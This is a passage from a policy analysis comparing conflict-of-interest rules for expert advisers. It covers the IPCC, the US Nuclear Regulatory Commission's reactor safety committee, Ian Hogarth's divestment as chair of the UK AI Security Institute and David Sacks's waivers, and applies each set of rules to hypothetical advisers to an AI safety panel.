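The IPCC's approach met its first public test in the same week that governments adopted the policy. On May 9, 2011, the IPCC announced a special report on renewable energy. In the first line of the press release, it said renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by mid-century. The full report didn't come out until June. The blogger Steve McIntyre then traced the figure to its source in a Climate Audit post titled *IPCC WG3 and the Greenpeace Karaoke* (2011).

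The figure came from a scenario in which renewables supplied 77% of the world's energy in 2050. It assumed low demand, no carbon capture at power plants and the closure of all nuclear plants by 2045. Its first author, Sven Teske, worked for Greenpeace, which had published a version jointly with a European renewable energy trade association. Pachauri wrote the preface to that version. Teske was also a lead author of the IPCC chapter that examined the scenario.

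McIntyre called for everyone in the responsible working group to be dismissed. Criticism from Mark Lynas, an environmental writer who accepts mainstream climate science, was more awkward for the IPCC. He asked how people would react if an ExxonMobil employee had been in Teske's position. Climate Audit's *Lynas' Questions* (2011) lists what he asked the IPCC, including whether Teske had any part in choosing his own scenario for closer study.

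Ottmar Edenhofer, co-chair of the working group, replied for the IPCC in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. He pointed out that the report had assessed 164 scenarios and endorsed none of them. The press release also mentioned a scenario with a 15% share for renewables. The German Aerospace Center had carried out the study, and a peer-reviewed journal had published it. The whole team, rather than any one author, had chosen the four scenarios to examine in depth. He added that leading experts will inevitably assess some of their own research, and that the US National Academy of Sciences does not generally treat this as a conflict when the work is one part of a larger body of evidence.

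Other defenders pointed to the rest of the author list. According to Skeptical Science, the report had three contributors from Chevron, one from the Petroleum Corporation of Jamaica and one from a mining company. The Jamaican contributor, Raymond Wright, worked on the same chapter as Teske. This answers the charge that Greenpeace had captured the report reasonably well, but it does not answer Lynas's narrower complaint, which would apply equally to an oil company's scenario.

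Edenhofer's figure of 164 also understates the significance of Teske's position, since the chapter examined only four scenarios closely and the press release opened with his. The second half of the Academy's rule says that assessing one's own work is a conflict when that is the central purpose of the review. The chapter fell somewhere between the cases covered by the two halves. Edenhofer did not say whether Teske had stayed out of the choice of scenarios. Recusing him from that decision would have been a very small burden on the IPCC and would have removed most of the complaint.

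The new policy could not have settled the matter, because the IPCC had not yet written the procedures for applying it and Edenhofer's working group was still preparing interim guidelines. The policy still has no specific rule about authors assessing their own work, although the InterAcademy Council had suggested considering one. Much of the damage came from the press release, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) pointed out. A conflict-of-interest form would not have prevented that damage.

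### Oil company employees in the current cycle

Since then most of the complaints have concerned the oil industry. In April 2017, 108 civil society groups asked the IPCC to reconsider two authors of its report on 1.5°C of warming, one from ExxonMobil and one from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The groups considered the appointments a violation of the conflict-of-interest policy (ETC Group, 2017). In the sixth assessment, a senior Aramco employee was one of two coordinating lead authors of a chapter, and a longtime Chevron employee was a review editor. Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist and a lead author of the same report, told Truthout that nobody had hidden these industry ties, but that filling out forms did not remove the conflict (*IPCC Reports Analysis of Fossil Fuel Industry Excluded from Policymakers Brief*).

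The IPCC reviewed all 664 authors of the seventh assessment under its conflict-of-interest process. One of them is Mustafa Babiker, a Sudanese economist who has worked for Aramco for almost two decades. The IPCC made him a coordinating lead author, and *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report* (Mathiesen, 2025) describes climate advocates' concern that this was corporate interference in science. Critics had called the proposal "political capture" before he was appointed. *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports a Saudi spokesperson's reply that the country works constructively to keep the reports rigorous. The IPCC (2025) had already disclosed Babiker's employer in the list of participants for an earlier planning meeting. The same list shows that Saudi Arabia, an Indian research institute and an international advocacy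 network had all nominated him.

The IPCC has also faced criticism from the other direction. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, objected to the appointment of Friederike Otto as a coordinating lead author. Otto studies how far climate change contributes to particular heat waves and floods. E&E News' *Climate critics try to discredit IPCC author* reported that her critics argue her work is meant to help lawsuits against oil companies. If they are right, her interest is a belief about who should pay for climate damage, which the policy would class as bias unless she stood to gain from the lawsuits herself.

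In March 2026 the Conflict of Interest Committee reported that its latest review had examined 46 updated forms from Bureau members, along with the working groups' annual reports, and found no conflicts of interest (IPCC, 2026). The reviewers evidently did not think a job at an oil company was a conflict that should keep an author out, and they may not have considered it a conflict at all. If they found no conflict, the rule requiring public reasons for an exception never applied.

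Defenders argue that energy companies know a lot about energy, and that a team with both Aramco and Greenpeace employees is more credible than a team of people who agree. That seems right for lead authors, but the argument is weaker for coordinating lead authors, who shape a whole chapter. The IPCC could do more to defend these appointments by publishing its reasons, without releasing anyone's private finances.

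### The four advisers under the IPCC's rules

Suppose the United Nations' scientific panel on AI adopted the IPCC's policy unchanged and considered the four hypothetical advisers as lead authors.

The shareholder would have to declare the lab equity if it was significant and relevant, even if the shares were not publicly traded. The panel would then ask whether the report could bring the shareholder a direct and material gain, which is harder to show for a survey of research than for a decision about one lab's model. If the panel found a conflict, recusal would be more practical than on the US testing panel, because a long report has chapters that would barely affect a lab's value. For example, a shareholder who could not sell might still write about AI in schools. The size of the holding would stay confidential.

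The former employee would probably have no conflict to resolve, because they have left the job and hold no shares. They might still mention the job in answer to the form's last question. If they had a pending application to return to the lab, they probably would have a conflict to resolve.

The grantee would have to disclose more than under the American rules. The form covers research support from any organization with an interest in the subject, and its guidance extends to funders' relevant interests. The panel might therefore learn about the donor's shares in AI labs, which FDA staff could easily miss. But it would probably not find a conflict, because the grantee is unlikely to profit directly from the report's conclusions.

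The campaigner fits the paragraph on bias almost exactly. They would list any seat on an advocacy group's board on the form, but their opinions would not disqualify them. The people choosing the team would look for authors with other views, and under these rules they could appoint someone who still works for a lab.

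## How do nuclear regulators keep their advisers apart from the industry?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, deals with much the same companies year after year, unlike an FDA committee. It can therefore publish a list of companies in the nuclear business and bar its senior staff and reactor safety advisers from owning shares in any of them. The ban does not cover past jobs, and many of the advisers have spent their careers in or near the industry, so the NRC relies on recusal for those ties.

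### The list of prohibited securities

The ban comes from the NRC's *Supplemental Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1994), 5 CFR part 5801. The list covers companies that operate nuclear power plants or have applied to, companies that make or sell reactors, engineering firms that provide services for them, and the main fuel and waste businesses. It also includes the parent companies of all these firms, bonds that a state or city issues mainly to pay for a reactor, and energy funds with more than 25% of their assets in companies on the list. The NRC updates the list at least once a year.

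The regulation's definition of securities includes stocks, bonds, options, interests held through a trust and short positions, which are bets that a share price will fall. The ban therefore also applies to someone who would profit from a reactor maker's failure. It has no minimum amount, so an NRC adviser may not keep even one share, whereas the general federal rules let an official ignore a small holding in a listed company.

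The ban covers the commissioners, the agency's inspector general and its senior executives. NRC's *Prohibited Securities* (2022), the agency's internal handbook on the subject, also lists the members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the NRC's main body of outside experts, who work part-time. PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust* (2026), a summary of the latest call for candidates, puts the commitment at about 100 days a year. Another NRC list includes the judges who hear licensing disputes, even those who serve part-time. Other part-time advisers are covered only if the agency decides that their duties require it, so a consultant on a narrow question might not be.

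Spouses and minor children may not own these securities either. The handbook exempts a spouse who lives apart from the employee and intends to end the marriage or separate permanently. Adult children, siblings and parents may own the securities.

An ACRS member must sign a form on appointment, either certifying that the household owns nothing on the list or naming each holding and the number of shares. The household then has 90 days to sell, and until it does, the member must stay out of matters that would affect the holding. The same period applies if the NRC adds a company to the list later, or if the member acquires shares through marriage, inheritance or a gift. In those cases the member must also report the shares within 30 days. The NRC's chairman can allow more time for undue hardship.

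The NRC also relies on self-reporting. A 2021 audit by the inspector general led the agency to clarify who collects and who keeps the forms, which suggests there had been some problems with the paperwork.

The chairman can also let someone keep a prohibited holding, on any of three grounds:

- the ban is not needed in that case to maintain confidence in the agency's impartiality;
- legal constraints prevent a sale;
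- the person is a special government employee, and selling would cause substantial financial hardship.

This waiver only permits ownership, so the person must still stay out of any matter that affects the holding unless they also get a waiver from section 208, the criminal statute. Under NRC's *Ethics Approvals and Waivers* (2009), the chairman could grant that second waiver to an advisory committee member on the grounds that the agency needed the member's services. Keeping the two waivers separate seems wise, because a good reason for keeping shares doesn't justify voting on the company's reactor.

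The rules are stricter about shares than about paid work. Full-time NRC employees need written permission before they take a paid job with a licensee, an NRC contractor, a nuclear trade association or a law firm that regularly appears before the agency, but special government employees, such as part-time advisers, do not. A part-time adviser could therefore do paid consulting, without permission under this rule, for a company whose shares the adviser is barred from owning. Section 208 might keep the adviser out of decisions about that client, but a continuing fee could easily matter more to someone than a few hundred dollars of stock.

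### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) in 1957 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints up to fifteen members for four-year terms and pays them by the day. They review the safety studies and license applications that the Commission refers to them, and they advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of safety standards. The committee had nine members in July 2026, according to the transcript of the NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026).

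ACRS approved its current rules of procedure, the *Bylaws* (2026), in March of that year. The full committee normally meets ten months a year, in public, and takes official positions only in its written reports. Members can follow a reactor design from early drafts to a final letter, so they have more time than an FDA committee to find a flaw, but also more time to get used to the applicant's way of thinking.

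The bylaws direct the committee to consider candidates' education and experience, their demonstrated skill in nuclear safety, the balance of expertise and possible conflicts of interest. Skill in nuclear safety is hard to acquire outside the industry and the government laboratories. According to his NRC biography, the chairman, Greg Halnon, completed a course for senior plant managers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organization. The vice chairman, David Petti, held senior scientific posts at the government's nuclear laboratory in Idaho. A committee without such people would probably be easier for an applicant to mislead, because nobody on it would know what usually goes wrong in a control room.

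Experience also brings friendships, old loyalties and habits of thought, which remain even if people sell their financial interests within 90 days. In an example from the NRC's summary of its ethics rules, the agency would have to consider whether an employee could be impartial when helping to inspect a company they had worked for within the previous year. A year is short compared with a thirty-year career, but a much longer period would exclude many of the people the committee needs.

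### How recusal works on the committee

The bylaws bar members from taking part in the committee's review of their own outside work. The rule has no time limit, so an engineer who helped design a cooling system twenty years ago would still have to stay out of the committee's review of it. Under this rule, Sven Teske of Greenpeace could not have taken part in the IPCC's assessment of his own energy scenario.

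A member with a conflict may stay in the room. The bylaws allow the member to ask for factual information, correct colleagues' mistakes and offer technical insights. The member should not say anything a reasonable person might take as praise or criticism of the work, or try to influence the committee directly or indirectly. When the committee drafts its report, the member may not propose or vote on changes related to the matter, or vote on the report itself.

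This is a sensible way to keep scarce knowledge available, but an insight can be hard to distinguish from an opinion. For example, a pump's former designer might mention that it passed a demanding test. The statement is factual, but choosing to make it may help the applicant, and the designer may not bring up a less flattering test. The committee's meetings are mostly open, but outsiders who listen to the designer still won't hear about the tests he or she leaves out.

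Members are responsible for recognizing their own conflicts and telling the staff before the discussion starts. In unclear cases, they are supposed to check with a specialist in the NRC's legal office. The committee's chairman can waive the restrictions in writing after consulting that office, and the NRC's chairman can do the same for the committee's chairman. Because federal law overrides the bylaws, such a waiver presumably cannot release anyone from section 208, but it could let a member review their own past work, which may raise no financial question.

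The members elect their chairman each year, so the person who grants a waiver is a colleague who may need the recipient's vote in the next December election. The bylaws do not require the committee to publish waivers, as the FDA must. Under the bylaws, each final report should note any member who recused themselves, so a reader of an ACRS letter can learn who stepped aside but not necessarily who received a waiver, though publishing both would take little effort.

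Under the committee's rule on bias, the vice chairman should preside over discussion of a controversial question if the chairman is a strong advocate of one side. The chairman can still argue and vote. If members disagree about whether the chairman is too committed, they settle it by majority vote, and a tie favors the chairman. Members who lose an argument can attach their own comments to the final report, and other members can endorse those comments.

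The committee sometimes hires consultants for subjects that its members do not know well. These consultants work under contract and must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the members.

### The 2025 executive order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Section 4(b) requires the government to reduce the personnel and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards "to the minimum necessary" for its legal duties. It also directs the committee to focus its reviews of permits and licenses on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

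The committee soon changed how it chose its work. A record from late 2025 shows that the ACRS put off discussing a Westinghouse report on accident analysis because the topic was not a high priority. The March 2026 bylaws, which refer to the order, direct the committee to concentrate on proposed reactors and safety standards and to advise on the hazards of existing plants only when the Commission asks.

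In November 2026 the NRC went further. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule, published on November 17, that limits the committee to the reviews the agency thinks the law requires. The main changes are these:

| Subject | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 15 members, no minimum | At most 15 members, minimum of 7 |
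| Renewal of reactor licenses | The Commission must refer every application to the committee | No duty to refer |
| NRC safety research | The committee reviews it every three years | No regular review |
| New regulations | The committee can propose one and receive a response within 90 days | No such power |

The Commission can still ask for a particular review or study. The notice also excludes subjects that the agency considers unrelated or only tangential to plant safety, including offsite emergency planning and physical security. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026. The NRC chose this fast procedure because it considers the change uncontroversial.

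Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who argued that the rule directs the committee's expertise to where it matters most, and Halnon, who also supported it. The argument has some merit, because time spent on routine renewals leaves the committee less time for reactors of a kind nobody has built. But aging reactors have safety problems of their own. The old rule, NRC's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, guaranteed a report on every renewal, and the public could normally read these reports.

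The signatories of a September letter to Nieh, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), had already questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. They asked the agency to explain what part the ACRS had played in 27 sets of new regulations. The ACRS did review at least some of that work. Its July 2026 report on one large proposal covered only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" aspects of five topics.

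None of this seems to have loosened the conflict-of-interest rules. The new bylaws contain the full set of recusal rules, and the ban on nuclear shares was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. That month the NRC reissued its general regulations on advisory committees and kept a section on reviewing members' outside interests. The regulations also limit each committee to the fewest members necessary.

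The smaller size still matters, because each recusal removes a larger share of the committee. For major decisions the bylaws require a majority of the current members, not counting those who have recused themselves. On a committee of fifteen with two recusals, seven members have to agree. With nine members and two recusals the number is four, and with seven members it is three, so three people could settle the committee's position on a new reactor. A chairman of such a small committee may be more tempted to grant a waiver, or to interpret a conflict narrowly, to keep enough experts in the discussion.

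### The four advisers under the NRC's rules

If the panel on mandatory safety tests for AI models copied the NRC's rules, officials would first have to list the companies whose shares its members could not own. The list would include the labs and Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind. If officials followed the nuclear list closely, they might add the companies that supply the labs with chips and data centers, just as the NRC includes engineering firms. Millions of people own shares in companies like these, so the ban would affect many advisers who have never thought of themselves as investors in AI. It would probably also cover some technology funds.

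The shareholder could not keep lab equity of any value, including unexercised options. Ninety days might be enough to sell shares in Alphabet, but selling shares in an unlisted lab might need the company's permission. If legal constraints prevented the sale, the shareholder could ask for a waiver. Even with that waiver, the shareholder would have to stay out of nearly all the panel's work, so the appointment would be close to pointless without a second one. Under the NRC's approach, this would at least be clear from the start.

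A former lab employee who left six months ago and holds no shares would have nothing to sell. For about another six months, the panel would have to consider whether the person could be impartial on matters involving the lab. After that, the main restriction would be the rule on past work. If the former employee had helped design the lab's safety tests, they could explain the tests to the panel but could never help judge them. They could probably help judge the rest of the lab's work once they had been gone a year.

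The ban would not affect the grantee, since it applies only to securities owned by the adviser, a spouse or a minor child. The grantee would not have to report on the form that the donor owned a large part of a lab. If the panel reviewed a testing method that the grantee had developed with the donor's money, the grantee would have to step aside, but only because it was their own work. The restriction would therefore not cover the panel's other decisions, including those that mattered most to the donor.

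The campaigner could serve, vote and attach a dissent to the panel's report. If the other members elected the campaigner as chair, someone else should preside whenever the panel discussed a controversial rule that the campaigner strongly supported. The same would apply to a chair who was an equally outspoken opponent of AI regulation.

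## What happens when an AI adviser owns shares in an AI company?

In June 2023, the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI. Hogarth owned part of Anthropic, one of the labs whose models the taskforce was going to study. His background helped qualify him for the job. He had a master's degree in machine learning and had co-founded the concert service Songkick and the investment firm Plural. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had invested in more than 40 start-ups through Plural, including many AI companies.

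### What Hogarth had to give up

The code of conduct for board members of UK public bodies requires them to declare private interests that conflict, or might seem to conflict, with their public duties. Ian Hogarth made an agreement about his interests with the permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public DSIT register last updated in February 2025, lists the agreement's main terms.

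Hogarth agreed not to hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. DSIT decided that four of his holdings fell within its scope, and he sold a fifth that did not:

| Company | Business | In scope? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lab that develops the Claude models | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | AI safety start-up | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Security for AI applications | Yes | Sold |
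| Stability AI | Image-generating models | Yes | Kept, but with no personal gain |
| Faculty | AI services and consulting | No | Sold anyway |

Including Conjecture and Lakera was sensible, although neither is a lab. Strict safety rules might lower the value of a lab but could easily raise the value of a company that sells safety or security. An adviser who owned shares only in the second kind of company would have a financial reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

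Hogarth kept his other investments without restriction because DSIT judged them unrelated to the institute's work. The register does not list those investments, so outsiders cannot check that judgment. It lists the companies he helps direct, including Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centers. If DSIT had used a list like the NRC's, which covers nuclear suppliers as well as reactor operators, a company like Oriole might have been on it.

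The register also covers his wife, who runs a carbon-removal start-up and has her own investments, which DSIT judged to be out of scope. Marriage can create a much closer tie to an AI lab, as it did for a philanthropic executive whose wife co-founded one.

### Why the sale price was fixed in June 2023

Hogarth sold his shares at a price calculated as of the date he became chair. DSIT wanted to ensure that he got no economic benefit from anything that happened after his appointment. Neither the FDA nor the NRC has a comparable rule in its procedures.

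Suppose an adviser owns 20,000 shares in a lab, worth £10 each on the day of the appointment, or £200,000 in total. Finding a buyer and getting the lab's permission to sell takes nine months. By then, new investors are paying £35 a share, so the holding is worth £700,000. Under the price rule, the adviser still receives £200,000, and the buyer gains the other £500,000.

Without the rule, the adviser would gain by selling slowly. During those nine months the adviser might praise the lab's safety work, or learn from confidential tests that its next model is unusually good. Even an adviser who did nothing wrong would struggle to prove that the £500,000 was unrelated to the job.

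It is less clear what should happen if the price falls. If the shares drop to £4, they are worth £80,000, and few buyers would pay £200,000 for them. The government could let the adviser sell at the lower of the two prices, but the adviser would then lose £120,000 and so would have a reason to protect the lab from bad news. The surest way to remove the adviser's stake in both rises and falls is a binding contract with a buyer, at a fixed price, on the first day. The register does not record whether Hogarth had such a contract, or what would have happened if his companies had lost value.

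It also doesn't identify the buyers or give the amounts and dates of the sales. The buyers matter because selling at a low fixed price could be a valuable gift to a friend or business partner. There is no evidence that this happened, and DSIT could have ruled it out by adding a sentence about the buyers.

Anthropic's value has risen many times over since June 2023, so selling probably cost Hogarth a lot of money. This is good evidence that he took the agreement seriously, but it also suggests that other investors would be hard to persuade to accept the same terms, since anyone who expects a lab's shares to multiply in value would have to care a lot about public service to give them up for a part-time role.

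Hogarth made a separate arrangement for his shares in Stability AI, under which he kept them but would receive no personal financial gain. A shareholder could do this by promising any profit to charity, for example, but DSIT has not published the details of Hogarth's arrangement or explained why he did not sell. Such an arrangement removes most of the financial motive, but a founder or early investor might still want the company to succeed for the sake of their reputation.

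### What he could keep doing

Hogarth continued to work at Plural, where he is a general partner. He agreed to stay out of the firm's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed to avoid a direct economic interest in such companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund, so he could apparently still profit from an AI company through such a fund.

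At the institute, he agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass confidential information to outside interests. The recusal seems narrow, because the institute also tests models, publishes results and distributes more than £15 million in research grants, and the published terms do not mention recusal from any of this. DSIT evidently relied on the sales to remove the conflicts, so that recusal would rarely be necessary.

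Section 208 would have treated Plural differently, because it counts a firm's interests as those of the people who run it. If Plural owned part of a company in the institute's scope, a US official in Hogarth's position would have had to stay out of particular matters affecting that company, even if he had played no part in the investment. The British agreement instead mostly limits what he does at Plural. The American approach protects the public better on this point, because the institute's decisions are the ones that need to be impartial.

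City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK* reported that Plural had moved its headquarters from London to Estonia since the agreement, and that a new Estonian company now owns Plural UK Management, in which Hogarth had controlled a 20% stake. The move is not evidence of a new conflict of interest, but changes like this are why an adviser who keeps an outside business needs to update the register regularly.

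### What critics objected to

In October 2023 The Citizens, a campaign group, published an attack on the taskforce, calling it "riddled with conflicts of interest". It objected to several members' ties to the effective altruism movement, which seeks to do good as efficiently as possible and has funded much AI safety research. Support for a philosophy is a bias rather than a conflict of interest, and The Citizens did not separate the two.

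The group's better argument was that the government had explained how it would handle the chair's interests but not the other members'. It pointed out that Paul Christiano, a taskforce member, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and that it was unclear whether he still had a financial interest in the company. The government could have answered this in one sentence. The group also noted that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the investment company of Matt Clifford, who helped organize the government's AI safety summit. This reverses the usual case, in which the adviser has money in the lab.

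The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published Hogarth's register, with the details of his agreement, on October 18, 2024, sixteen months after his appointment. The delay did not weaken the agreement, but until then the public had no register to check. By comparison, the FDA has to publish a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting it applies to.

Clifford's case shows a different weakness, incomplete disclosure. He later joined the institute's board and wrote the government's AI action plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records that he, too, sold his shares in Faculty. But Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund* found that the register omitted some of his other interests. While writing the plan, he was on the advisory board of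 Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million investment fund focused on AI. The register also omitted investments held through Entrepreneur First, which held a stake of about 12% in a health technology company for Clifford and other investors. That company had earned at least £27 million from the National Health Service in four years.

Clifford replied that the Hakluyt role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and advised no AI company for the fund. He also said he had never worked on health policy affecting the technology company. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests to the department. Democracy for Sale understood that DSIT had left out Entrepreneur First's investments because they were commercially sensitive.

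If this account is right, Clifford followed the rules and officials decided what to make public. Ian Blackford, a member of the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, called this a "failure of government". Confidentiality is a reasonable concern for a private company, but DSIT could have published the company's name without its finances.

### Who chairs the institute now

Hogarth still seems to be the chair. His register gives the end of his latest term as December 9, 2025, but the AI Security Institute's website listed him as chair in June 2026, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* called him the chair that July. In September the government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not mention a new chair.

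Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that made the agreement, in July 2026 and moved the institute to a new office serving the prime minister and the cabinet, according to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026). Someone in that office presumably now enforces the agreement, but the government should say who, because the terms depended on a promise to DSIT's permanent secretary.

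UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that the institute also has a new director, Henry de Zoete. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says he has personally invested in more than a hundred start-ups. There does not seem to be a public register of his interests. He may have declared everything and sold whatever was necessary, but the public knows less about his investments than about the chair's.

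### The waivers for David Sacks

The United States took a different approach with David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump appointed him to shape policy, not as a safety expert, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes him as one of the key architects of the administration's AI agenda. He is still a useful comparison because section 208 applied to him as a special government employee, and he had more money in the industry than most scientific advisers do.

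The White House counsel gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for digital assets in March and another for AI later in the year. According to the March memorandum, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to him. He also sold some AI holdings but kept many others. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI.

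Both waivers relied on the section 208 exception for interests not substantial enough to affect the integrity of the official's work. The counsel reasoned that Sacks had sold his most important holdings and that the rest were small relative to his wealth. The FDA used similar reasoning in John Kirkpatrick's waiver, but he had at most $50,000 at stake and advised on one injection, while Sacks advised on policy for a whole industry.

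The Times argued that Sacks's policies could benefit his own investments and those of his friends. It also criticized his filings for omitting the value of the holdings he had kept and for classing many companies as software or hardware firms even though they advertised themselves as AI businesses. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict. She said he had followed the ethics officials' instructions about what to sell and that the job had cost him money.

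Sacks may well have lost money in office, but an adviser who loses money may still make decisions with the remaining shares in mind. The reply that he followed ethics officials' instructions is stronger, since an official who does so has done what the law requires. Critics who think those instructions were too lenient have more of a complaint against the White House than against Sacks.

The American method had one advantage over the British one, in that its waivers named a legal standard and gave the public a document to argue about within months. Hogarth's agreement was much stricter and required him to sell his direct stakes in the labs, but the public got its terms later and with less explanation. A government could do both by requiring sales at a fixed price and publishing its reasons at once.

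Axios reported that Sacks left the White House in 2026 and joined the president's science council, which also includes the heads of technology companies.

### Why lab shares are harder to deal with than drug-company shares

Shares in a private AI lab have no public price and can't be sold in minutes, unlike the stock in large drug companies that the FDA encounters when it screens doctors.

If an AI company's shares are not publicly traded, their price usually comes from the latest funding round or an independent valuation. Both can be months out of date in a fast-growing industry. Investors in a funding round also tend to buy preferred shares, which are repaid first if the company fails, so an employee's ordinary shares may be worth less than the price those investors paid. An agency that uses a dollar threshold to identify conflicts of interest could therefore reach different answers depending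 on which valuation it used.

Selling is difficult too. Private companies commonly require shareholders to get company approval for a sale, or reserve the right to buy the shares before an outsider can. Some let employees sell only in occasional organized sales, and may exclude people who have left. The next sale could fall after an adviser's 90-day deadline to divest. The adviser would also have to ask the company for help, which is awkward for someone about to advise on it.

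Many employees do not own ordinary shares. They may instead hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, or stock units, which are promises of future shares. These awards vest over several years, meaning that the employee gradually earns a full right to them. Employees who leave normally lose the part they have not yet earned. Private companies often add a second condition, such as a stock-market listing or a sale of the company. A former employee may have worked long enough to meet the first condition but still be waiting for the second. This person has nothing to sell today but could receive a large sum after joining a government panel.

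A waiver or a recusal leaves that interest in place. Giving up the award would be the cleanest solution, but it might cost the adviser a great deal of money. The lab could instead pay a fixed sum for the award when the adviser is appointed, following the logic of Hogarth's price rule. It would have to pay before the adviser started work, because US law restricts outside payments for government service.

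US officials who have to sell shares can often defer the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved assets, such as government bonds or diversified funds, but special government employees cannot. An outside adviser who joined a lab early could therefore owe tax on nearly the whole value of the shares in order to advise the government for a few days a year.

The federal exemption for small holdings does not help with shares in a private lab. Besides the $15,000 limit for companies that are parties to a matter, the 2009 text of section 2640.202 sets two higher limits, and for company shares these also require a publicly traded security:

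- up to $25,000 in companies that are not parties but that the matter would affect;
- up to $25,000 in any one company, and $50,000 in all affected companies together, for a matter that concerns a whole class, such as a rule for an industry.

On a panel advising on mandatory tests for the most capable models, a member with $20,000 of stock in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could take part without a waiver, but a member with $200 of shares in a private lab would need one. The rule makes sense for officials who have to value thousands of holdings quickly, but it is oddly stricter for people who worked at a start-up than for people who invested in a large company.

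The exemption for diversified mutual funds does not normally cover private venture funds either, so an American adviser could not rely on the exception that Hogarth's agreement makes for passive investors in a collective fund.

A stock-market listing would solve part of the problem. Once a lab's shares traded publicly, they would have a daily price, an adviser could sell them through a broker, and the small-holdings exemption would apply. But few former employees would qualify, because years of stock awards at a successful lab are usually worth far more than $25,000. Companies that go public also commonly bar employees and early investors from selling for about six months, so an adviser covered by such a ban could not sell the shares to end the conflict until it expired.

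A listing would also spread lab shares more widely. Many advisers who have never worked in AI would own a little of a lab through their pension or an index fund. Most of these interests would be exempt, and should be, since hardly anyone would change their advice for a few dollars in a pension. A bigger concern is that people who knew confidential test results would be more tempted to misuse them, because they could trade on them immediately.

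### Rules for the institutes' own staff

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a specific rule about which AI shares its staff may own. This matters because staff do most of the testing. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, with experience from companies, universities and nonprofit labs, and its senior leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them could easily have joined with equity in AI companies.

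General rules still apply, so staff at either institute are not free to own whatever shares they like. British civil servants must declare any shareholdings they could benefit through their official position, and must follow instructions about keeping or selling them. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its employees are subject to section 208, and those in sensitive jobs must file financial disclosure reports. Either institute may also have stricter internal rules.

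Outsiders cannot tell how officials apply the general conflict-of-interest rules. A researcher who owns shares in an AI lab might have to sell them, or only avoid work on that lab's models. The difference matters when only a few people on a team know how to test for a particular danger. If the team's one specialist in biological weapons owns shares in Anthropic, recusal could leave nobody qualified to test Anthropic's models for that risk.

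CAISI could fairly easily adopt a list of prohibited securities like the NRC's, since only a handful of labs develop the most capable models. US agencies can add their own ethics rules with the approval of the Office of Government Ethics, as the NRC did. UK AISI could publish the terms it already uses, including whether staff must sell at the price on their first day. This would also help recruits, who need to know what will happen to their equity before they resign from a lab.

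## What happens when an AI adviser comes from an AI company or leaves for one?

Ian Hogarth could sell his Anthropic shares, but an adviser who used to work at an AI company can't get rid of the loyalties that come with that job. An official who hopes to join a lab also has a reason to avoid annoying it. Because most experts have some connection to the labs, governments rely mostly on temporary restrictions. The US has a specific rule for new officials, while the main British rules cover people who leave government.

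### The American one-year rule

In the United States, section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations, *Personal and business relationships* (Office of Government Ethics, 2025), covers executive branch employees, including CAISI's staff. Employees have a "covered relationship" with any organization they worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. If that organization is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality, the employee should stay out of the matter unless an ethics official clears them to take part. For a former employer, this restriction lasts until one year after the employee resigned, even if they have already cut all financial ties to the company.

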